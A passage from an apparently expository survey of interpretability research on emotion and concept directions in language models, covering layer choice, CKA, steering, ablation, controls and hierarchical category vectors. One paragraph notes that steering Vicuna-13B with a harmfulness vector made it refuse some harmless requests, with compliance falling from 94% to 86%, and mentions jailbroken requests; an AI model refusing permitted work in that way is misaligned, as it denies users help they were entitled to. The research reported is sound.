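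Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, report something similar for Llama 3.1-8B, using Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. They compared the components with the model's own ratings of the emotion words. The first component correlated with valence at 0.89 as early as layer 4. No single component correlated with arousal above 0.54, but a regression that combined several components reached 0.87. Part of that increase is expected, because a regression with more components will fit the same 27 emotions better. When tested on 44,728 single words with human ratings, the resulting axes had correlations of at most 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Single words give little idea of how intense a situation is, so this test may be too hard for arousal.

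The layer where a probe works best also depends on what it has to distinguish. *Whether, Not Which* used 96 short scenes that convey an emotion through events alone and 96 neutral scenes on the same topics. It reports that in six models, probes separated emotional from neutral scenes perfectly in early layers. Probes that had to pick one of eight emotions did best in the middle to late layers.

The location of the best layer means little, however, when many layers score almost perfectly. On texts with emotion words, the eight-way probes scored at least 0.999 out of 1 in every model, and the layer with the top score was anywhere from 52% to 100% of the way through the network. In Llama-3-8B, it was layer 18 for the base version and layer 32, the last one, for the version trained to follow instructions. Both layers scored 1.000, so the difference in their location is not good evidence that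 this training had a large effect.

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses *activation patching* to look for the layers that affect the output. The model is first given a message such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" and then a neutral one about receiving an email. During the second run, the researcher replaces the activations at one layer with those from the first run and measures how far the next-word probabilities shift towards words like "congratulations". In three small models, the layer with the largest effect was typically 53 to 66% of the way through the model for good news and 14 to 27% for bad news.

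This result needs confirmation. An effective patch for bad news lowers the score, and it is unclear from the description of the method whether "maximum" ignores the sign. If the sign counts, the maximum for bad news would fall where patching has the least effect, which could well be an early layer. The choice of tokens also matters, because replacing the activations of every token at any layer would reproduce the first run exactly.

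### Two models with opposite profiles

Van der Ben and colleagues provide the clearest case of two models differing in depth. They ran Apertus-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) on the stories that each of the two had written. They computed emotion vectors at nearly every layer and correlated the first two principal components with human ratings of valence and arousal.

The highest correlation with valence was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 in Claude. But the two models reached these values at very different depths:

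| Layer | Apertus, own stories | Apertus, Gemma's stories | Gemma, Apertus's stories | Gemma, own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 13 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 21 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 23 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 31 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The layers where the first component correlates with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) differ between models. In Apertus, the correlation is near zero for the first half of the network, then climbs within a few layers. In Gemma, it is high by layer 13 and drops sharply between layers 16 and 17. Sofroniew and colleagues did most of their work about two-thirds of the way through Claude. Somebody who used the same relative depth in the other models would find valence at layer 21 in Apertus, but would get correlations of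 only 0.02 and 0.10 at layer 28 in Gemma and might conclude that Gemma doesn't represent valence.

Results from other models don't establish which profile is typical. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) compared the arrangement of emotions at each layer with human ratings of valence and arousal. The match was better than chance at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B but at only 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B, including all of the last 14. Choi and Weber kept only the comments whose emotion the model named correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. This selection may make the layers look more orderly than they would on ordinary text.

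### How the arrangement can stay the same while valence moves

Van der Ben and colleagues checked whether Gemma's whole arrangement of emotions broke down at layer 17, using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). At each layer, subtract the average of the emotion vectors from every vector, then make a table of the dot products between all pairs. If K is the table for one layer and L the table for another,

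CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of emotions i and j. This is the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 if the emotions have the same arrangement at both layers, apart from overall size, and close to 0 if the arrangements have little in common. It resembles the comparison that Sofroniew and colleagues made, but dot products also take the lengths of the vectors into account.

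In Gemma, CKA changed smoothly with depth and was at least 0.73 between any two layers, so there was no sudden reorganisation at layer 17. A small example shows how the correlation with valence could collapse anyway. Suppose that a layer places four emotions according to valence (first entry) and arousal (second entry):

excitement (1.1, 1), calm (1.1, −1), anger (−1.1, 1), sadness (−1.1, −1)

They vary slightly more in valence than in arousal, so the first principal component is valence, and its correlation with valence is 1. At the next layer, the sizes swap:

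excitement (1, 1.1), calm (1, −1.1), anger (−1, 1.1), sadness (−1, −1.1)

The first component is now arousal, and its correlation with valence is 0. The CKA between the two layers is 0.98. All the information about valence is still in the model, but it is now in the second component.

Something like this may have happened in Gemma, and van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the model preserves valence through the collapse. A CKA of 0.73 is not enough to show this, since deleting valence from the example would still leave a CKA of 0.64. The smoothness is better evidence, because deleting the largest component in a single layer should produce a visible step. They correlated valence only with the first component, and correlating it with the next few would be an easy way to check whether it survives.

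The valence axis can also turn between layers. If the next layer stored arousal in the first entry and valence in the second, excitement would be at (1, 1.1) and calm at (−1, 1.1). All the dot products would be the same as at the first layer, so CKA would be exactly 1. But the valence direction would change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.

To test whether the valence direction turns from layer to layer, van der Ben and colleagues computed it at each layer and compared the results. When Apertus read its own stories, the cosine between any two layers' directions never exceeded 0.49, even among the later layers, where valence correlated well with the first component. When Gemma read its own stories, the directions agreed to some extent within three groups of layers (2 to 8, 9 to 14 and 28 to 40). They note that some of this turning may be noise, and there were only nine stories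 per emotion. Still, a valence direction computed at layer 23 may be a poor measure of valence at layer 30, although both layers track valence well.

Apertus did reorganise between layers 11 and 22, where CKA between layers fell as low as 0.33. Layers 2 to 11 had nearly identical arrangements to one another, as did layers 22 to 31. The correlation with valence rises at about the point where the reorganisation ends.

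### The effect of the stories

The correlations for arousal depended more on which model wrote the stories than on which model processed them. The best correlations with Gemma's stories were 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma, while neither model exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's stories. Since Apertus also did better with Gemma's stories than with its own, an advantage for a model's own writing can't explain the difference. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and physical detail, but they haven't tested this.

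The low values may be mostly noise. A correlation over 171 emotions typically varies by about 0.08 by chance, and 0.21 is the highest of 31 layers. The highest values also occur in implausible layers: layer 1 in Apertus and layer 40, the last one measured, in Gemma. A researcher who had only Apertus's stories might report that Apertus represents arousal at the beginning and Gemma at the end.

The stories can also change how strongly valence appears at each layer. At layer 4 of Gemma, the correlation was 0.67 with Gemma's own stories and 0.01 with Apertus's. A finding that valence appears at a given layer therefore applies to a particular model and set of texts.

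### Choosing a layer

These results are a good reason to test and report every layer. A single layer can mislead even when the rule for choosing it is sensible. Hollowell decided in advance to use the layer two-thirds of the way through each model, which for Gemma 2 2B is 17.33. The correlation with arousal was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. The whole increase from the 2B to the 27B base model was only 0.17, so rounding up or down could create or remove nearly all of it. In the same study, instruction tuning seemed to make the arrangement of emotions more stable across the later layers, but this effect disappeared when he left out the final layer. He recommends repeating such comparisons with one layer dropped at a time.

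Testing every layer creates a different problem, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 60% at each of 40 layers, and a researcher tests it on 100 texts. Each measured accuracy will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 71% on average. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer on one set of texts and reporting its accuracy on another.

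*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) uses cross-validation on the training texts to choose a layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It picked layer 11, where a probe classified emotions with 65.6% accuracy in cross-validation and 63.6% on held-out texts. Layers 8 to 17 did about equally well, so the choice of layer 11 has no special meaning. To avoid picking a layer that did well by chance, Khan and colleagues average each emotion's score over three neighbouring layers and favour layers that do well on each of two datasets. They chose layer 14 in one small Qwen model and layer 18 in the other, and used those layers in all their later tests.

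A missing cluster is not a good reason to rule out a layer. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) compared how accurately 27 emotions could be told apart at different layers with how distinct their clusters were, measured as the variance between emotions divided by the variance within them. In Qwen3-8B, the clusters were more distinct at layer 20 than at layer 22 (1.52 against 1.21), but accuracy was lower (21.7% against 30.5%). Accuracy also rose and fell across layers, with 15.8% at layer 16 and a peak of 37.2% at layer 24.

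The same caution applies to the early-layer t-SNE plots in *Representation Engineering*, where the six emotions had not yet separated. To argue that a layer doesn't represent fear, a researcher would at least have to show that a probe trained on that layer fails on new texts. Even then, the information might be at a different token. For example, in Claude's early layers, researchers can tell whether the user has denied an emotion from the activation at "now", but not from the activation at the colon before the reply.

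## Changing the activations to test whether the model uses the direction

A fear direction can separate fearful texts from angry ones at a carefully chosen layer even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Researchers test whether the model uses the direction by changing the activations along it while the model runs and observing the output. The results need careful interpretation because almost any large change to the activations will change the output somehow.

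### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and the number α sets how hard to push and which way. The researcher also has to choose the layers and tokens at which to do this.

Ablation subtracts whatever part of h lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v / |v|²) v

To remove several directions at once, a researcher first finds perpendicular directions q₁, q₂, … of length 1 that span the same space, and then subtracts the projection on each of them:

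h′ = h − β[(h · q₁)q₁ + (h · q₂)q₂ + …]

With β = 1 the removal is complete, and with β = 0.4 it takes out 40% of each projection.

Steering with a fixed α changes every activation by the same amount, but ablation can change one activation a lot and another not at all. The toy activation (2, 1, 3) has a projection of 3.6 on the happiness direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and ablating that direction removes 93% of the activation's squared length. The activation (4, 5, −3) has a projection of zero, so ablation does not change it.

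### Strength and side effects

The value of α means little by itself, because activations are much longer in some layers and models than in others. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also reports a relative strength,

η = |αv| / r

where r is the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer. Adding 2v to (4, 5, −3), which has a length of about 7.1, is a push of 28% relative to that activation. Khan and colleagues use pushes of 1% to 5%. Wang and colleagues use a setting that works out at about 14% in each of ten consecutive layers, and Sofroniew and colleagues use 50% in their experiment on preferences. If v is at right angles to the activation, a push of 5% turns the activation by 3 degrees and a push of 50% turns it by 27.

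*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes sample replies from the chat model CrystalChat as a happiness vector is made stronger and applied at more layers. In the example, a user insults the model and says they don't like it anymore. With a weak vector at the last layer only, the model asks why the user is upset. With a stronger vector at the last 11 layers, it says it is very happy that the user likes it. With an even stronger one at the last 15 layers, it repeats phrases like "Share happy and sunny weather!" in a loop. A score based on counting cheerful words might well be highest for this last reply.

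*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that the coherence of Qwen2.5-7B's text fell sooner and more steeply when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. A standard test of instruction following didn't detect the early stages of this breakdown, so a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the steered text makes sense.

Steering can also do damage because it changes the activations in the same way for every input, including inputs that don't need it. Zou and colleagues added a harmfulness vector to the model Vicuna-13B so that it would refuse more harmful requests. The model did refuse more of them, but the share of harmless requests it followed fell from 94% to 86%. They then added the vector only when the activation already pointed along it and subtracted it otherwise. With this method, the model followed 88% of harmless requests and refused more of the harmful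 requests that came with a jailbreak.

Raj measured such side effects for seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal but no emotions, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, he looked for the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general tests within a limit. He then tested that strength on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still changed reliably and the accuracy loss stayed within the limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the settings passed, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points.

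A setting can fail the 1-point limit even if steering does no harm on average, because the lower end of a 95% confidence interval has to stay within the limit. For example, if steering changes 5% of the answers on a test of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, the score stays the same but the interval reaches down to about −1.1 points. Some of the failures are therefore probably due to noise. However, some settings that met the limits on the three tests still damaged abilities that those tests don't cover.

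If steering with a fear vector makes a model worse at everything, a change in what it writes about fear is poor evidence that the model normally relies on that vector.

### Random directions as controls

The usual control is to repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. Zou and colleagues did this in an experiment on memorised text, in which LLaMA-2-13B completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations exactly. After the researchers subtracted a "memorisation" vector, this fell to 47.6% or 37.9%, depending on which texts they had used to compute the vector. Random vectors lowered it only to 85.4% and 87.4%, so most of the drop was due to the particular direction. *Adding* the memorisation vector also lowered the score, to 81.6% and 84.5%. A vector of that length lowers the score by a few points in almost any direction, so this smaller drop is weak evidence of an effect specific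 to the memorisation vector.

Random vectors are a rather weak control, though. They spread evenly over thousands of dimensions, while activations vary mostly along far fewer. Later layers probably respond mainly to those, so a random vector may do little because it lies mostly outside them. Raj adds two stricter controls. One is a vector computed from the same texts with the labels shuffled, which should lie in the part of the space that the activations occupy. For the other, he matched vectors by how much they change the model's output on unrelated material, measured by KL divergence, instead of by their length. The real vectors did substantially better than all three kinds of control.

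It also helps to check that steering is selective. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* measured how adding one emotion's vector changed the probability of that emotion's label and of five others. On average, the matching label became more likely and the others less likely. Random vectors and vectors at right angles to the emotion vectors also had some effect, but didn't produce this pattern.

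### Five directions for utility

The comparison of methods in *Representation Engineering* is an early example of a direction that reads a concept well but hardly affects the model. Zou and colleagues used pairs of scenarios in which one is more desirable than the other, and computed a utility direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B in five ways:

- the difference between the activations for the words "Love" and "Hate"
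- the first principal component of unlabelled scenarios
- the difference between the centres of two clusters that the k-means algorithm found in unlabelled scenarios
- the difference between the averages of the desirable and undesirable scenarios
- the weights of a logistic regression

For the correlation test, the researchers used each direction to pick the better scenario in new pairs. For the manipulation test, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier then checked whether the continuation with the direction added was more positive. For the ablation test, they removed the direction and measured the drop in accuracy.

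The direction from logistic regression predicted utility best but changed the continuations little or not at all. This fits the method, which picks the direction that most cleanly separates the two groups, even if the activations hardly vary along it and later layers barely respond to it.

 

Like the difference of averages, the two methods that used no labels (principal components and k-means) did well on all three tests. However, the manipulation test is limited because its sentiment classifier measures how positive the continuation sounds, not how desirable the situation is. A vector made from "Love" and "Hate" could pass by changing only the tone, which may be why it steered well even though removing it made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

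For emotions, the paper reports that adding an emotion's vector consistently shifted the tone and behaviour of the model's replies.

### Emotion vectors and stated preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences between activities. They wrote a list of 64 activities in eight categories, ranging from helpful and engaging to aversive and unsafe. They showed the model two at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer. They started the model's answer with an opening bracket, then compared the model's scores for "A" and "B" as the next token.

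The 4,032 comparisons gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded the emotion vectors' readings at the words for the activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. These are two of the more striking results among 171 emotions, but chance can't explain them, because with 64 activities even the highest of 171 chance correlations would typically be well below 0.5.

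For the steering test, the researchers split the activities into two equal groups. In one group, they added an emotion vector at the words for each activity, at a strength of 0.5 in the middle layers. They left the other group unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". These shifts are large, but they would not normally reverse the model's preference for the trusted task over the fraud, which are 1,882 points apart.

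The researchers repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. The correlation between an emotion's readings and preference predicted how much steering with that emotion shifted preference, and in which direction (r = 0.85). Logistic regression lacked this agreement between reading and steering in the utility experiment. The result also partly makes up for the weakness of random controls. All 35 vectors came from the same kind of stories and were applied at the same strength, so they would have had about the same effect if only the size of the change to the activations mattered.

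Steering can also change a model's answers by pushing it towards a label such as "A", regardless of what the label stands for. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random ones using different answer encodings. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original encoding and zero with the reversed one, so the vectors seem to have worked partly by favouring certain labels. This is unlikely to explain the preference results, because there are 64 × 63 = 4,032 ordered pairs of activities. The model must therefore have seen every pair in both orders, and a general push towards "A" would cancel out. The emotion vectors also came from stories, which have no answer labels.

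The experiment is good evidence that the vectors can change the preferences the model states, but weaker evidence that they represent separate emotions. Suppose the model favours whatever has a high reading on a single pleasantness axis. Each emotion vector would then shift preferences according to how much of that axis it contains, and its readings would tend to correlate with preference for the same reason. The steering effects of the 35 vectors would therefore line up with those correlations, as they did in the experiment, even if nothing specific to bliss or hostility mattered. Removing the pleasantness component from the vectors and steering with what is left would help to show whether anything specific to each emotion matters.

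Adding a "hostile" vector at the words "format data into tables" might also change what the model takes the activity to be, rather than how much the model favours it. The researchers also examined how steering affects the model's understanding of the options. Adding a vector half as long as a typical activation may change the activations far more than any ordinary description of an activity does, so the size of the shifts is weak evidence of how much emotion vectors contribute to unsteered choices.

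Sofroniew and colleagues call these "self-reported preferences", and the model never has to carry out the option it names. According to *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), earlier work found that stated preferences become more coherent in larger models but are often inconsistent when they concern the AI itself. The paper also cites Anthropic's warning that models' reports about themselves may mainly reflect training pressures.

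Training for the assistant role can't fully explain this, though. Before that training, Claude had similar preferences, except that it was less averse to misaligned and unsafe tasks. Hollowell points out that steering shifted those preferences too. The link between pleasant emotions and preferred activities may therefore come from ordinary human writing, in which people mostly choose what they expect to enjoy.

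### Removing emotion directions from two small models

Khan and colleagues combined reading, steering and ablation in one study, with more careful controls than most. They asked whether two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, use emotion directions when labelling a text as positive or negative. They derived the directions from Reddit comments labelled with eight emotions and ran the main test on tweets.

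The emotion readings contained a lot of information about sentiment. A classifier given only a tweet's eight readings was 88.66% accurate in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger one. Accuracy was 53% and 54% with readings on random directions, and 92% and 93% with the whole activation. On sentences from film reviews, accuracy with the emotion readings was 82% and 79%.

To steer the models, they averaged the four positive emotion vectors and subtracted the average of the four negative ones, which gives a valence vector. They added it to the activations at the tokens of the tweet, subtracted it in a second run, and took half the difference in how strongly the model favoured the answer "positive" over "negative". They did the same with 50 random directions and with a sentiment vector computed from labelled tweets. At a strength of 5%, the responses were:

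| | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original valence vector | 0.112 | 0.276 |
| Valence vector with neutral components removed | 0.393 | 1.214 |
| Sentiment vector | 0.398 | 1.305 |
| Median of 50 random directions | 0.057 | 0.136 |
| Largest of 50 random directions | 0.187 | 0.590 |

The responses are differences in log-probability, so 1.214 means that the odds of "positive" became about 3.4 times as high. The original valence vector shifted the answer as expected in both models, but at least one random direction had a larger effect. Without these controls, a researcher could have reported the shift as a success.

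The cleaned vector did much better than the original. Most of the original vector probably lay along the component that accounts for over 99% of the variance of neutral text in these models. Because all the vectors had the same length, that would have left little of it to change the sentiment. In the smaller model, the original vector's cosine with the sentiment vector was only 0.08, compared with 0.72 after cleaning.

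The ablation removed the whole space spanned by the eight emotion vectors, which has seven dimensions because the vectors sum to zero. Accuracy on 600 tweets fell by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one. Removing seven random directions lowered accuracy by only 0.78 and 0.46 points.

This large difference is hard to interpret because removing the emotion directions changed the activations much more than removing the random ones did. In the smaller model, seven random directions out of 896 contain about 7/896, or 0.8%, of an activation's squared length, while the emotion directions contained 4.7%. In the larger model, the random directions contained 0.35% and the emotion directions 8.1%. Removing *any* seven directions along which the activations vary a lot might have hurt just as much.

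Khan and colleagues therefore removed only a fraction β of the emotion part. They chose β for each tweet so that the change was as large as in the random removal. The squared length of the change grows with β², so β must have been around √(0.77/4.66) = 0.41 in the smaller model and 0.21 in the larger one.

| Accuracy on tweets | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 87.17% | 87.50% |
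| Random directions removed | 86.39% | 87.04% |
| Emotion directions removed, same disturbance | 84.00% | 85.94% |
| Extra loss from the emotion directions | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

The extra losses correspond to about 14 and 7 of the 600 tweets. Both remained significant after a correction for eight comparisons, but only the smaller model's result did under a stricter method. On 600 film-review sentences, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after the correction. The researchers had also looked at the 600 tweets in earlier analyses, so they treat all these results as exploratory.

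They conclude that the results "do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism", mainly because the emotion directions overlap heavily with sentiment. The seven-dimensional emotion space contains 59% of the squared length of the sentiment vector for tweets in the smaller model and 57% in the larger one, while a random space of the same size contains about 1% or less. Removing the emotion directions therefore removes much of the model's information about sentiment, so it is expected to label sentiment less well. A stricter test would compare the emotion directions with seven directions that overlap just as much with sentiment but come from texts about something else, such as product quality.

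The study also gives an example of information in the activations that the model doesn't fully use. On a larger set of tweets, the smaller model's own answers were right 85.88% of the time, while a classifier that combined those answers with the emotion readings was right 92.14% of the time. Some of this gain may come from the classifier learning how the tweets' labellers used "positive" and "negative". When the researchers applied such classifiers to 20,000 Amazon reviews without retraining, adding the emotion readings changed accuracy by between −0.30 and +1.58 percentage points, compared with a classifier that used only the model's answers.

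### Neurons and attention heads

Wang and colleagues tried to find the neurons and attention heads that write emotion directions into the residual stream of LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct.

They first tried ordinary steering, removing the instruction to reply with an emotion and adding that emotion's vector at the last token of the user's message. On 480 new texts, the replies expressed the intended emotion 91.22% of the time, according to GPT-4o-mini with some manual checks. The rate was lowest for surprise, at 67.71%.

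A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Its contribution to anger is therefore its activity times the projection of that vector onto the anger direction. The researchers ranked all neurons by this number. They couldn't rank attention heads this way, so they switched off one head at a time and measured how far the reading for the emotion fell.

Switching off the top two to four neurons in every layer sharply reduced the emotion reading when the model was told to reply with an emotion. Switching off up to 128 per layer made little further difference. Switching off a few attention heads per layer had a similarly large effect, while switching off randomly chosen neurons or heads had almost no effect.

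Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that these parts are necessary for emotional expression. But they picked the neurons because they add to the reading on the emotion direction, then used that same reading to measure the effect of switching them off, so a drop was almost guaranteed. To show that these parts are necessary for producing emotional text, they would have to check whether the replies still sound angry. The random neurons may also have been less active than the selected ones, in which case switching them off disturbed the model less, as removing random directions did in the Qwen models.

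The evidence that the parts are sufficient is stronger, because it comes from the text the model generated. The researchers assembled a circuit for each emotion from the top neurons and heads across all layers. Without instructing the model to express an emotion, they shifted the activity of these parts by the average difference that such an instruction makes. The replies expressed the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, and 100% of the time for surprise. The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons but a good number of heads, so the heads may carry general emotional information while the neurons are more specific. It isn't clear that circuits are inherently better than steering, since the two methods may have changed the activations by different amounts.

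In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering worked over 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Instructing the model to express those emotions still worked well. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. The steering strength or the choice of layers may also have been wrong for this model, so the failure doesn't show that the model has no direction for anger.

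### When steering starts to work during training

If steering depends on how a model organises its activations, it might work only after a certain amount of training. To test this, She and colleagues used CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters whose developers released copies saved during pretraining. They briefly trained each copy on dialogues so that it could hold a conversation. Without this training, one copy responded to an insult with an advertisement for a music album. They computed vectors for the same six emotions as Zou and colleagues, using principal components of paired differences, and added these vectors to the activations in the top ten layers.

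ChatGPT rated the intensity of the emotion in each reply. Adding the anger vector had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when the effect rose sharply. The model could express anger in response to a prompt well before that. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and the results for them were still inconclusive at the end.

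The readings changed at a similar time. Before 48% of pretraining, readings on the anger vector looked like noise for scenarios the researchers had not used to compute it. After 68%, these readings were high in the upper layers. So the model may have represented anger in some form all along, but only later in a way a single direction could capture.

The exact timing is less certain than the general pattern. The researchers used the same scaling factor for every copy, but the length of activations can change during training, so the push may have been stronger relative to the activations in some copies than in others. In a second model, the best factor was about a third as large. ChatGPT also rated each reply against an angry reply from the fully trained model, which may have favoured later copies because they write more like that model. Adding random vectors with the same relative strength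 at each stage would show how much of the jump at 68% is specific to anger.

### Recovery is still rare

Zou and colleagues describe four kinds of experiment: correlation, manipulation, ablation and recovery. Correlation and manipulation are now routine for emotions. Ablation is less common, and Hollowell's replication in Gemma leaves both steering and ablation for later work. Researchers still rarely test recovery, which means removing a concept completely and then putting back only the direction. Neither the utility comparison nor the study of the two Qwen models includes a recovery test. Wang and colleagues' circuit experiments come closest, but they add an emotion to a neutral prompt without first removing the model's own representation of it, so the rest of the network could still help produce the emotional replies.

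The Qwen results show why complete removal is hard. After Khan and colleagues removed all seven emotion dimensions, the models still labelled 78% of the tweets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They changed the activations only at the tweet's tokens and only at one layer, more than halfway through the network. By that layer, attention heads had probably already copied some of the sentiment to the tokens after the tweet, where the model produces its answer.

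A recovery test would therefore also have to remove sentiment at those tokens, and keep removing directions until accuracy was close to 50%. The researchers could then restore only the valence component. If accuracy returned to about 87%, that one direction would be enough for the task, without the differences between joy and gratitude or between fear and disgust.

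## Dogs and other everyday categories

Most experiments so far concern emotions. *Representation Engineering* has one figure on dogs, with sample outputs, and later studies of everyday categories mostly cover broader ones, such as animals and mammals. These studies still give a fairly good idea of what a dog direction would look like and how to test for one.

### How Zou and colleagues computed a dog vector

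Zou and colleagues took ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a standard dataset for training models to follow instructions, and gave each one to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B with and without the sentence "Think about dogs when you answer the question". They used LAT to compute a vector from the differences between the two sets of activations. In the sample outputs, the model wrote more about dogs when they strengthened this vector during writing and less when they suppressed it.

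The scenarios used for emotions involved the emotion, but the Alpaca instructions used for dogs have nothing in particular to do with dogs. The dog vector therefore captures what changes when a user tells the model to think about dogs, which may differ from what changes when the model processes text about dogs.

The two versions also differ in more than dogs, because only one contains an extra request. If the first entry of an activation represented dogs and the second represented having an extra request to keep in mind, the vector might be (3, 2). Adding it would still produce text about dogs, so readers couldn't detect the second part from the sample outputs. Comparing with "Think about chairs when you answer the question" would cancel that part, but it would also subtract chairs from the vector. Averaging over a hundred other topics would make this side effect negligible.

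### A test that would fill the gap

The paper has no plot for dogs, no accuracy figure for picking out texts about dogs, and no count of how often the steering worked. It also doesn't compare dogs with wolves, cats or pets. (In the same section, Zou and colleagues edit the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and there they do check a neighbouring fact: the Louvre stays in Paris.)

A vector that makes a model write about dogs could stand for several things, and a few kinds of text would tell them apart:

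| If the vector stands for | A spaniel barks at the postman | A cat sleeps on a sofa | A wolf crosses a frozen lake | A man eats a hot dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | high | low | low | low |
| The word "dog" | low | low | low | high |
| Pets | high | high | low | low |
| Dogs and their wild relatives | high | low | high | low |
| Animals | high | high | high | low |

A researcher could collect a hundred texts of each kind, with the word "dog" appearing only in the hot dog texts, and measure how often a dog text scores higher than a text from each other column. The texts in every column should share the same settings, so that differences in score don't come from details like sofas and lakes.

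To test steering, one could count how many of 500 replies at each steering strength mention dogs, cats, wolves or furniture. Mentions of cats might increase even with a perfect dog vector, since people who write about dogs often mention cats. A fair comparison would therefore use unsteered replies that mention dogs equally often because the user asked for them. If the steered replies mention cats much more often than the unsteered ones, the vector is probably closer to "pets". One could also compute vectors for cats and wolves in the same way and check whether each mainly increases mentions of its own animal.

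### Animal, mammal and dog as vectors

A dog is also a mammal and an animal, so a dog direction can't be entirely separate from the directions for those categories. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) works out how the three directions should relate. Its theory covers only the model's last step, which gives each token y the score h · g(y), where h is the final activation and g(y) is the token's vector in the output matrix.

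They start from what an "animal" vector should do. Adding it to h should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't change the odds of a mammal against a bird, or of "dog" against "cat". Adding a vector a changes the difference between the scores of "dog" and "cat" by

a · g(dog) − a · g(cat)

This is zero only if the two dot products are equal. The same is true for any two animals, so every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. By this measure, "cat" and "dog" are equally animals. Words for things that aren't animals must also share one value, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. Park and colleagues choose the vector's length so that its square equals the animal words' shared dot product. This gives each category a vector with a definite length as well as a direction.

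Four words with three entries each are enough for an example. The numbers in the table are dot products:

| | Animal (2, 0, 0) | Mammal (2, 2, 0) | Dog (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" (2, 2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| "cat" (2, 2, −4) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| "eagle" (2, −2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "daisy" (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector leaves (0, 2, 0), which distinguishes mammals from other animals and is at right angles to the animal vector. Subtracting the mammal vector from the dog vector leaves (0, 0, 2), which distinguishes dogs from other mammals and is at right angles to the mammal vector. Park and colleagues prove that the difference is always at right angles to the broader category's vector in any hierarchy of categories whose vectors meet their definition.

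The vectors for the categories themselves are not at right angles. In the example, animal and mammal have a cosine of 0.71, and mammal and dog have a cosine of 0.82, because the dog vector contains the whole mammal vector. The dog vector still doesn't make "cat" more likely, because its animal and mammal parts each raise the score of "cat" by 4 and its last part lowers it by 8.

A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, is represented as a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the category vectors. Four categories normally form a tetrahedron. With only mammals and birds, the shape is a line segment, here from (2, 2, 0) to (2, −2, 0), at right angles to the animal vector.

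### Testing the theory on 957 categories

Before measuring any of this, Park and colleagues *whitened* the output matrix by shifting and rescaling the token vectors so that they varied equally in every direction. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2B. They computed each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest.

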